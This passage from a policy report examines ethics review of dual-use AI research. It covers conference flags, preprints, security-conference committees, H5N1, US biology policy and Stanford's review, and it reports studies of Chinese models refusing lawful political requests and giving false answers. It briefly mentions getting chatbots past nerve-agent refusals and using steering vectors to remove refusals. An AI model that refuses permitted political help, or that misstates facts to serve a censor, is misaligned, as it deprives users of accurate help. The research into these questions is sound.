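The remaining author accepted several concerns as "fair points" but thought the central criticism was about presentation. The team cut the part of the paper that reviewers had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Nishi and colleagues present this as an example of authors adapting a paper for publication without redirecting their research. That may be right, but the new round of annotation seems to be more than an editorial change.

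### How far to trust the 83%

The largest uncertainty is what happened to the 1,411 of 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers for which Nishi and colleagues found no later version. They acknowledge that some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. If none of these papers was abandoned for that reason or changed, the flags preceded a change in 4% of cases (76 of 1,857). If all 1,411 were abandoned because of the flag, the flags stopped or changed 80% of the projects. Neither extreme is plausible, but the study alone cannot narrow the range.

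Estimates of how many rejected papers later reappear differ widely, so it is unclear whether flags cause extra abandonment. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that 28.8% of 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR between 2017 and 2025 reappeared online or at another venue. That is close to the 24% of flagged papers that Nishi and colleagues traced, which would suggest little extra abandonment. But Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced 54% of the papers that NeurIPS had rejected seven years earlier.

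Huang's figure may be too low because it relies on similar titles. Huang also reports finding records in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, for 27,843 of all 36,113 submissions. Even if every submission without a record was rejected, about two thirds of the rejected papers had one, although some of these may be records of the ICLR submission itself. The flagged papers also had less time to reappear, since many of them date from 2026.

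Other problems affect the 446 papers that did reappear:

- Some of the flags were mistaken, and ignoring a mistaken flag is reasonable. If a quarter were mistaken and none of those led to a change, the share of valid flags followed by a change in methods or procedures would rise from 17% to about 23%.
- A rhetorical change is sometimes exactly what a conference wants. Reviewers often respond to a dual-use concern by asking for a better discussion of misuse, and authors who add one have complied. Counting these changes, authors responded to the concern in 51% of cases.
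- Nishi and colleagues used the year of publication to rank candidates, but do not describe checking that each version appeared after the reviews. A preprint that authors posted before they saw the flag would count as "no observable change".
- They did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway. Four researchers assigned the categories and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

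The study also leaves out the roughly 640 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn. Reviewers had the most influence over these papers, since authors who satisfied them had a better chance of acceptance. The 83% therefore describes only authors whose papers were rejected or withdrawn, and reviewers could no longer require anything of them.

The researchers expect similar behaviour at other conferences because the review process is similar, though they say the rates may differ. NeurIPS sends nearly all its flagged papers to ethics reviewers, whereas ICLR's chairs sent only a minority in 2023, and this difference could matter a good deal. Many ICLR authors may have received just a ticked box and a sentence from one technical reviewer, which is easier to dismiss than a full ethics review. But ICLR also leaves the criticism online under the authors' names, which ought to make them more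 willing to respond.

Even with these adjustments, most authors who published a later version probably did not change the research itself. The study gives much weaker evidence about how many harmful projects the flags ended.

### Why rejection seldom withholds a method

NeurIPS allows preprints and provides an option for them in its paper template. Authors may not label the public version as under review at NeurIPS, and the organisers may object if authors advertise it aggressively. These limits protect authors' anonymity during review and apply whether or not a paper is dangerous.

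ICLR releases all manuscripts upon submission, which is why Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) class it as "fully open" in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. For the 2027 conference, ICLR announces its decisions twelve weeks after the deadline, and papers withdrawn in the meantime stay public.

Code can become public in the same way. If ICLR authors upload it with the paper or link to it in the text, anyone can eventually get it. They can keep it private by sending the link in a comment visible only to the reviewers and chairs. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) notes that authors sometimes put code on public sites such as GitHub while a paper is under review.

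Early posting is common, but estimates vary. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that about 20% of submissions in an early ICLR sample were on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, before the authors received a decision. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, report higher figures for ICML 2023, with over 25% posted before the submission deadline and over 50% before the authors saw their reviews.

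The ICML figures come from an experiment in which authors with several submissions ranked their own papers. Su and colleagues could match only 1,527 of the 2,592 ranked papers to a public record with citation data. If the percentages refer to those 1,527, they leave out most papers that never appeared online. Even if none of the others went online early, at least 29% of the ranked papers were public before the authors saw their reviews. The researchers also matched 678 of 2,530 ranked submissions to a GitHub repository, but they do not say when the code appeared.

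Authors have little reason to wait for a decision before posting their papers online. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers on arXiv had higher acceptance rates than papers not on arXiv. Posting may not be the cause, since stronger papers may be more likely to be posted, but there is no sign that it lowers a paper's chances.

A rejected paper can also go to another conference. ICLR states that authors may submit it elsewhere "modified or not", and the NeurIPS rule against submitting to two places applies only while NeurIPS is reviewing the paper. Cortes and Lawrence tracked the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS did not present in 2014. They found 427 at other venues, 177 only on arXiv and 76 as files with no stated venue. The most common destination was the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent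 out its decisions, which left enough time to reformat a paper but not to redo an experiment.

A previous rejection does not seem to hurt a paper's chances much when reviewers do not know about it. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that, in each of four years, papers already online for more than three months at the ICLR deadline had a higher acceptance rate than other submissions. Many of these papers had probably been rejected by another conference first.

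Some rejected papers become very influential. At ICML 2023, seven of the 22 papers in Su and colleagues' sample with more than 150 citations were not accepted. One paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations by 2021 than all but two of the 414 papers it accepted.

A conference could ban preprints until it decided on a paper. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* mentions this as an extreme way to protect anonymity, and warns that it could slow the spread of new knowledge. A ban might keep a dangerous method private during review if the conference also kept submissions confidential, but the authors could post the paper the same day it was rejected.

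### What a conference can still withhold

The usual reply is that a conference controls prestige and attention even if it doesn't control access. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the organisers make this case for peer review in general. They write that review identifies which findings deserve "broad attention", gives research credibility with people who cannot judge it themselves, and helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing resources. Cortes and Lawrence write that companies have begun to consider publications at top conferences in performance reviews. Losing a publication can therefore seriously harm an author's career.

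Some evidence suggests that a paper's venue affects how much attention it gets. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched language papers at general machine learning conferences with the three papers closest in content from the same year at specialist language conferences. The papers at the general conferences received about 75% more citations. The study attributes the gap to the venue rather than to who publishes there, but papers on the same subject can still differ in quality. All the papers were published at conferences, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of venue than about the effect of not being published.

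The ICML experiment allows a more direct comparison of accepted and rejected papers. Papers that authors had ranked first among their own averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months if ICML accepted them and 12.4 if it did not. Those they had ranked last averaged 13.8 and 6.4. In both groups, accepted papers had a little over twice as many citations. Some of that difference must reflect quality, since reviewers try to pick the better papers. The rejected papers also still received a fair number of citations.

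Huang's results are less favourable to the prestige argument. Huang used citation patterns among ICLR submissions to measure how far a paper redirected later research. Rejected papers that reappeared scored about the same as accepted ones. Huang could not observe the papers that vanished, so rejection may still have ended the influence of many others.

For some dual-use work, citations also measure the wrong kind of attention. They reflect interest from other researchers, but a government that wants to censor a model needs only a few engineers who have found the preprint. Less attention might slow the spread of an obscure method, but it would do less to hide a solution that the government's engineers are already searching for.

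Prestige could work better as a deterrent, by discouraging researchers from starting projects that conferences will refuse, but only if researchers know what conferences refuse and why. Participants in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, the interview study of security and privacy conferences, thought rejection alone makes the author more aware of ethics but does little for the wider community. NeurIPS has the same problem because its rejected papers stay private by default.

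Nishi and colleagues' interviews slightly support the idea that conferences shape norms. The author whose team cut part of its paper said reviewers "have so much power shaping what stories get seen". But the reviewers influenced what the team published, which may be a poor predictor of what it will study next. There seems to be no study of whether researchers avoid a subject after a conference rejects papers on it for ethical reasons.

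### Should authors disclose earlier flags?

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, and would not have to follow the earlier judgment. The technical reviewers and area chair would not learn where the paper was previously submitted, its scores or the contents of its earlier reviews.

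The best argument for this is that a second panel will often miss what the first one noticed, as happened with the two NeurIPS committees in 2021. Authors who resubmit an unchanged paper therefore have a good chance of avoiding the concern entirely. NeurIPS makes this more likely by telling reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, a rule meant to protect anonymity.

Confidentiality matters because knowing about an earlier rejection biases reviewers. In a randomised trial reported in *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), 133 inexperienced reviewers assessed 19 papers. Those told that a paper was a resubmission scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Nishi and colleagues' design would shield the technical reviewers from this bias, but the ethics reviewer would still know about the earlier objection. The trial did not test ethics flags, which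 might have a stronger or weaker effect.

Authors already worry about this bias. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences, and 41% ranked it as the most important effect of fully open review. About 30% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences, and over half of those who explained why mentioned this bias. Only 27% supported releasing all rejected papers. A confidential disclosure rule would be less demanding for authors than public release, but if only some conferences adopted it, authors who wanted to hide a flag could submit to the others.

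Earlier ICLR flags would also be hard to keep confidential, because they are already on a public website. When Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML and an economics and computation conference, more than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they had been assigned. A reviewer who did this with a paper previously submitted to ICLR could find the old reviews and the authors' names.

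Organisers could use public records to check some disclosures by comparing new submissions with flagged ICLR papers, although Nishi and colleagues had to read 601 pairs by hand to be sure of their matches. For papers that NeurIPS or ICML had rejected privately, organisers would have to trust the authors or get the information from the other conference. NeurIPS already reserves the right to share the identities of people who violate its code of ethics with "sister conferences". Sharing every flag would be much harder to justify, because a flag is only a suspicion.

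The extra work seems manageable if conferences share it. About three quarters of the flagged papers in the study were rejected or withdrawn. At that rate, roughly 820 of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 would be too. If half of those went to ICML, its 56 ethics reviewers would each have about seven more papers. A chair could reduce that number by discarding obvious mistakes first.

Disclosure would be most useful when the next ethics reviewer could check for a specific fix, such as removing names from a dataset or obtaining consent. With a general alignment method, there may be nothing comparable to check, and the new reviewer would face the same question as the last one.

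## Stronger review in security, biology and research funding

Ethics review at machine learning conferences may be weak because it relies on volunteers, a tick box and loosely worded rules, or because reviewers see the research only when it is finished. Security research, biology and a grant programme at Stanford University have each tried stricter review, and comparing them helps to distinguish between these explanations.

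| Model | When reviewers see the work | What they can do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences | After the authors submit a finished paper | Advise the program chairs, who can reject it | Harm from the experiments or from publishing the results |
| US biology policy | Before funding, then at least once a year | Advise the funding agency, which may not pay for prohibited work | Seven ways of making a biological agent more dangerous |
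| Stanford grant review | After a proposal wins on merit, before the money arrives | Hold up the money and advise the funder | Risks to a society, to groups within it and to other societies |

### Security conferences

Security researchers began arguing about ethics in the 2000s, when some wanted to infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to study them. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* traces what followed at the four leading security conferences, using 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, seven years before NeurIPS required impact statements. The other three conferences had done so by 2017.

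Formal ethics committees came later, partly because of a scandal. University of Minnesota researchers had submitted deliberately vulnerable code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper in 2021. In 2022, that conference and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) now has one too. The fourth conference, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), leaves ethics to the chairs of its subject tracks.

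The committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS, reading the papers that technical reviewers flag and advising the program chairs. Some interviewees worried that technical reviewers would overlook ethical problems, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers. That would be an easy way to estimate how many problems the reviewers miss, which machine learning conference organizers don't seem to know.

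USENIX Security was much stricter about disclosure. In 2025 it became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper, and it gave authors an extra page for it. It rejected over 20% of papers in the first submission cycle, primarily because the section was missing. By comparison, NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in all of 2021. But the USENIX figure mostly measures how many authors overlooked a new rule, since even a harmless paper was rejected if it lacked the section, and a harmful paper that included it still went on to review.

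The argument for requiring the section from everyone is that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. More than half of the interviewees said writing such sections helped them reflect, but two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A program chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement. The 2026 guidelines ask authors about the people affected, the impacts, the mitigations and the decision to proceed. The decision is worth asking about because few of the papers on attacking agents that Happe and Cito read stated one explicitly.

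The clearest advantage of security conferences is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes. Interviewees said their field had the most experience in this area and could write the most rules for it. They still wanted exceptions, such as for manufacturers that had broken earlier agreements or that take years to change their hardware.

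Authors who have not warned the manufacturer can often do so while the paper is under review. Reviewing at publication can work here because most of the harm has not happened yet and a particular company can prevent it. It comes too late for people whom the researchers mistreated during an experiment.

The four security conferences are still inconsistent. One interviewee had seen one of them reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees complained that individual conferences change their guidelines every year. They rated a joint ethics board for all four at an average of 4.00 on a five-point scale, but doubted that the conferences' timetables and separate managements would allow it. They rated adding outside ethics experts higher, at 4.60, and USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025. The researchers had told interviewees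 to ignore feasibility, so the scores mainly reflect how much they liked each idea.

Organisers have occasionally published a controversial paper with a warning on its first page. They did this with a 2015 paper on Encore, a system for measuring web censorship that could have endangered users in countries with repressive governments. Some interviewees thought such warnings made the decision transparent. Others thought they set a bad precedent, and one pointed out that authors often post preprints without the warning.

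The committees also see a study only after it is over. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought there weren't enough people to offer this. Two senior interviewees said that a service for authors with ethics questions had closed, partly because few people used it. They also suspected that authors whose work needs a committee's attention often don't think about ethics beforehand. If they are right, early review has to be compulsory to reach the projects that need it most.

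### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to keep a dangerous method out of a published paper was in biology. In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers usually use as a substitute for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

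The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, read both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. The editors held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full details to scientists and health authorities who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but it lasted about a year.

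Officials never set up a working system for restricted sharing. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could set up such a system quickly. Supporters of publication also argued that knowing the mutations would help health workers recognise dangerous strains in birds. The advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

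Conditions for review at publication were about as favourable as they could be. The board had two papers, a recognised hazard, several months, expert members and editors who were willing to wait, and it obtained a delay and some revisions. Fouchier had already described the results at a scientific meeting in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. Machine learning conferences have far more papers and far less time, so they should expect to do worse. The board's main difficulty, however, was that it had no practical way to limit publication of the method to the people who should have it, and more staff and clearer rules would not have changed that.

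### Current US policy on dangerous biology

The US government now concentrates on the decision to fund an experiment. Its first detailed policy on dual-use biology, in March 2012, covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The latest version, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and replaced a 2024 policy. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one centres on the possible consequences of the research.

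The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways. These include making it spread more easily, changing the species it can infect, and making it resist treatment. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The H5N1 experiments were intended to make a virus spread more easily, so they would probably not qualify for federal money today.

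Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it could, they and a committee at their institution analyse its risks and benefits before applying for funding. If the agency is interested, the researchers and the committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The institution's committee checks funded projects at least once a year. Researchers whose work may have come to meet the definition must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

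The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declared no problem. Conferences have no equivalent audit, since the NeurIPS chairs searched only for keywords related to familiar problems.

Journals have a small role in the policy. Editors "could consider" more stringent review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks them to. ASPR (2026), the preparedness office of the US health department, adds in a summary of the policy that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. So even in biology, the field with the most experience of dangerous papers, the government relies mostly on deciding which experiments to fund, before there is a paper to review.

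There are no results to judge yet. Agencies have 180 days from July 20, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research continues until they have done so and the review system exists. (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the date of implementation, which is when the government's list of foreign entities of concern was due.)

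Critics already object to the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted by CIDRAP, argued that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would impede the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some supporters of tighter regulation also fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. A rule about consequences can cover new hazards that a list of pathogens would miss, but it is harder to apply because applicants and reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce. The NeurIPS human-rights clause is hard to apply for the same reason, since it depends on what somebody could do with the research.

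The policy does not yet cover privately funded work, although the government plans to explore ways of doing so. It also mostly exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, until somebody proposes to make the agent. This boundary is sensible in biology, because a design can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes the agent, a separate step that needs money and equipment. An alignment method is already software, so a developer who wants to misuse it faces no comparable step at which a regulator could intervene.

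### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The program chairs of NAACL, the language technology conference, had wanted universities' institutional review boards to take over much of their ethics review. But according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, under US federal rules the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This means a board can protect the people in an experiment but is not supposed to consider how a government might use the findings.

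Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Its founders describe the first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). They partnered with a university institute that awards grants for AI research, which agreed not to release any money until applicants had completed the review.

Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then say how researchers in their field should reduce these risks and how their own design does so. Bernstein and colleagues added the questions about reducing risks after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

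The institute first chooses, on merit, which proposals it wants to fund. At least two faculty members, usually one from a nearby field and one from a different discipline, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. Proposals that cause little concern pass with comments. For the rest, the applicants reply in writing or meet a panel chair, and they may promise changes to the project. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute decides.

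In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41, so the review did not filter any out. Bernstein and colleagues wanted the panel to coach researchers rather than filter grants, although panellists tended to behave like ordinary reviewers.

Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 small-grant projects answered a survey about the review. Of those who responded, 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All were willing to go through it again, though roughly eight of the 26 or so who answered would do so only if required. Of the 16 grantees interviewed, four could name something they had changed, including one who was considering rebuilding a study of buildings and well-being around privacy. Six others said it was too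 early to point to a change but expected some influence. Another could not act on the panel's advice because the data were already collected, so even review at the funding stage can come too late.

These results are encouraging but not strong, because they rest on researchers' own reports and there was no comparison group. Some researchers had applied to the programme because it included ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The results are also hard to compare with those for the flagged ICLR papers, where few authors changed the research itself. Nishi and colleagues compared the papers, and a researcher can feel influenced without changing anything that a reader could see.

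In one first-year case, a team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote images for environmental work. The team acknowledged that intelligence and military organisations in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own, and promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panellists objected that naming a malicious use does not prevent it, and that the team had only assumed that malicious users would prefer other datasets. They offered suggestions, did not require a reply, and let the project proceed.

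The panel may well have been right, because the project might have added little to what those governments could do. Unlike conferences, the panel saw the work early, could withhold funding and had members from several disciplines. Yet it still obtained only a promise about how the researchers would use their own models, which does not bind anyone else.

The panel pressed harder on a proposal for a system to sense stress at work, which repressive governments or employers might use to monitor people. The researchers eventually promised that every paper from the project would explain the system's privacy protections and why they mattered. That commitment is firmer, but its effect depends on later users choosing to keep the protections.

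Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in a response to the US National Science Foundation that by late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in grants. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged inappropriate applications or impacts in 0.6% of main-track submissions. A NeurIPS flag is meant for serious concerns, whereas the Stanford figure includes any misuse risk that applicants or panellists raised. But the gap is probably also partly due to the Stanford process requiring everyone to look for such risks.

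Stanford HAI also describes a project much like the drug-discovery example of dual use. The researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised from the examples in the statement form that their tool could help somebody find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A conference reviewer has two weeks, which is too little time to start a process like this.

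### Use conditions on published papers

Conferences could adopt some of these ideas without gaining more power to reject papers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about military uses of AI, proposes that conferences add a form on which authors would list foreseeable military applications, when they object to deployment, and conditions for using the work. An author might specify, for instance, that nobody should use the method in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Readers would see the conditions with the paper, software could read them in the conference's repository, and researchers would come to see it as unethical to build on the work in ways that violate them.

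The form would improve on current disclosure by requiring authors to say which uses they oppose. Enforcing the conditions is much harder. Sahoo and colleagues concede that repositories have no power over users outside their legal jurisdiction, that people can copy and redistribute code, and that users can lie about their plans. They also accept that a repository can restrict a particular program or model but not the scientific knowledge behind it. An engineer can rebuild a training method from its formulas without downloading anything that carries a condition.

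Beyond conferences, they propose committees with a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research. They support this with a simple model of responsibility in a chain of *n* organisations, such as a university, a funder and a contractor. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ(*n*) = α^(*n*−1) / *n*

where α is the chance that each further organisation in the chain coordinates with the rest. With their default values of α = 0.95 and six organisations, ρ is about 0.13. With a veto, they set ρ to 1. The model therefore illustrates their argument but does not test it, because it simply assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable.

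Sahoo and colleagues would leave inquiry and publication free, because governments have used national security as an excuse to suppress inconvenient research. They are not entirely consistent, since they also list review before publication among the missed chances to restrain facial recognition. The veto would apply only to risks defined in advance, including mass surveillance of political opponents. Their example rule would exempt general research on autonomous systems unless there was specific evidence of a weapons application. Like the direct-path test at NeurIPS, this would let most general methods through.

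### Hazards, victims and money in alignment research

Alignment research only partly meets the conditions that each of these models relies on. The biology policy depends on experts being able to name hazards in advance, which they often can in catastrophe-specific safety research. A paper on removing knowledge of pathogens from a model has to identify the dangerous knowledge, and a biologist could check whether the paper releases too much of it. A general steerability method has no comparable list of hazards. A committee could list political censorship as a forbidden use, but a paper on the method might contain nothing about censorship for a reviewer to find.

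Vulnerability disclosure depends on someone who is able and willing to prevent the harm. Some alignment research fits this well. If researchers find a way to get a chatbot to answer requests about nerve agents that it would normally refuse, they can warn its developer and wait for a fix. The same duty would backfire if the chatbot had been trained to refuse political questions. Researchers who found a way around that refusal would have to report it to the censor first, and the people who benefit from the workaround would lose it. When the developer is causing the harm, there may be nobody suitable to warn.

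Stanford's review depends on researchers needing the money. It can influence university scientists, although they can apply to other funders, but it has little influence over companies that pay for their own alignment research. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting other resources, such as permission to hire interns or permanent staff. The company would then be judging research that it wants for its own products. A government that censors is even less likely to deny a method funding on the grounds that it would help with censorship.

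Review before a project starts can influence what researchers work on. They can still choose to address a particular danger instead of making models more obedient in general, or plan to test whether their method also makes censorship easier. Conference reviewers see the paper after the work is done, when they can ask for a discussion of those choices but can hardly ask the researchers to change them.

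## How current rules would treat alignment papers

Some developers do train models to censor. Chinese law makes companies responsible for the political content of their models' output, and researchers have measured how often those models refuse political requests.

### What Chinese regulators require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Banned content includes anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article covers terrorism, obscenity, discrimination and privacy, which also concern developers in other countries.

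A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file their algorithms with the state. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

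Research is exempt from these duties until someone offers the resulting service to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can develop and publish an alignment method without meeting them.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 safety risks. Eight fall under violations of core socialist values, and the rest include discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard.

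The section on refusals requires companies to have a bank of at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about China would do badly. Developers need a model that answers some questions about Chinese history acceptably and refuses others, and general steerability methods offer that kind of control.

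The standard also suggests that developers fine-tune a model on safety data labelled by annotators, and fix problems that appear in service through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The annotators' rules should cover all 31 risks. This process is very close to preference training. But companies may not follow every detail. In a note to the English translation, the editor writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition in China's AI industry.

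### How Chinese models answer political questions

In the broadest comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

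When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain all of it.

Some models gave false or evasive answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and left out the Great Firewall. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8%, within the GPT range, so the evidence of inaccuracy is weaker than the evidence of refusal.

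Most of these models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025. Pan and Xu also counted short answers containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, which could confuse ignorance with censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found a similar problem in tests about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but some apparent refusals came from models that did not recognise the person.

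Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, largely avoided this problem by asking for help with ordinary political tasks. They wrote 72 requests involving lawful, nonviolent activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which made 216 prompts in all. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and the American ones were two GPT models, Claude and Gemini. In English, they refused at these rates:

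| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. Political scientists have found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates a good deal of criticism but suppresses posts that could mobilise people. The models allowed less criticism than the censors do, refusing about 42% of requests that only expressed opposition.

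The 86.1% figure is for English prompts, and most people in China would presumably write in Chinese. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because models deflected more often, for example by hedging heavily or suggesting official channels. Deflections made up 23% of Chinese answers and 2% of English ones. Counting them as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its English level. *Refusal Steering* (2025) likewise found Chinese models changing the subject, leaving out information or substituting state-aligned narratives.

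American systems also refused more requests set in China, so a refusal about China does not prove that a government wanted it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) lists sensitive Chinese topics, such as the one-child policy, among those that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, although the tool flagged only 2.4% of content overall.

### Did published alignment methods produce the refusals?

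Chinese companies use published alignment methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as a widely adopted framework and cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for it. Like standard preference training, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning objective rewards good answers and penalizes drifting too far from a reference model. This does not show that DeepSeek used the method to train political refusals.

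Some refusals may not come from the model. On its official service, DeepSeek checks each query against a list of keywords. A match sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model with 11 safety standards, and the system can then retract the conversation. One standard is that responses should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another forbids teaching people how to get around network restrictions. A company can censor a service this way without changing how it trains the model.

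However, a filter cannot explain every case. *Refusal Steering* applied a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity while it runs, to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The original model refused to answer a question about young Chinese people's opinions of their political system, while the steered model gave a balanced answer. If changing the model's internal activity removes a refusal, at least part of the cause must be inside the model. The result doesn't show whether the refusal came from the original training text, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

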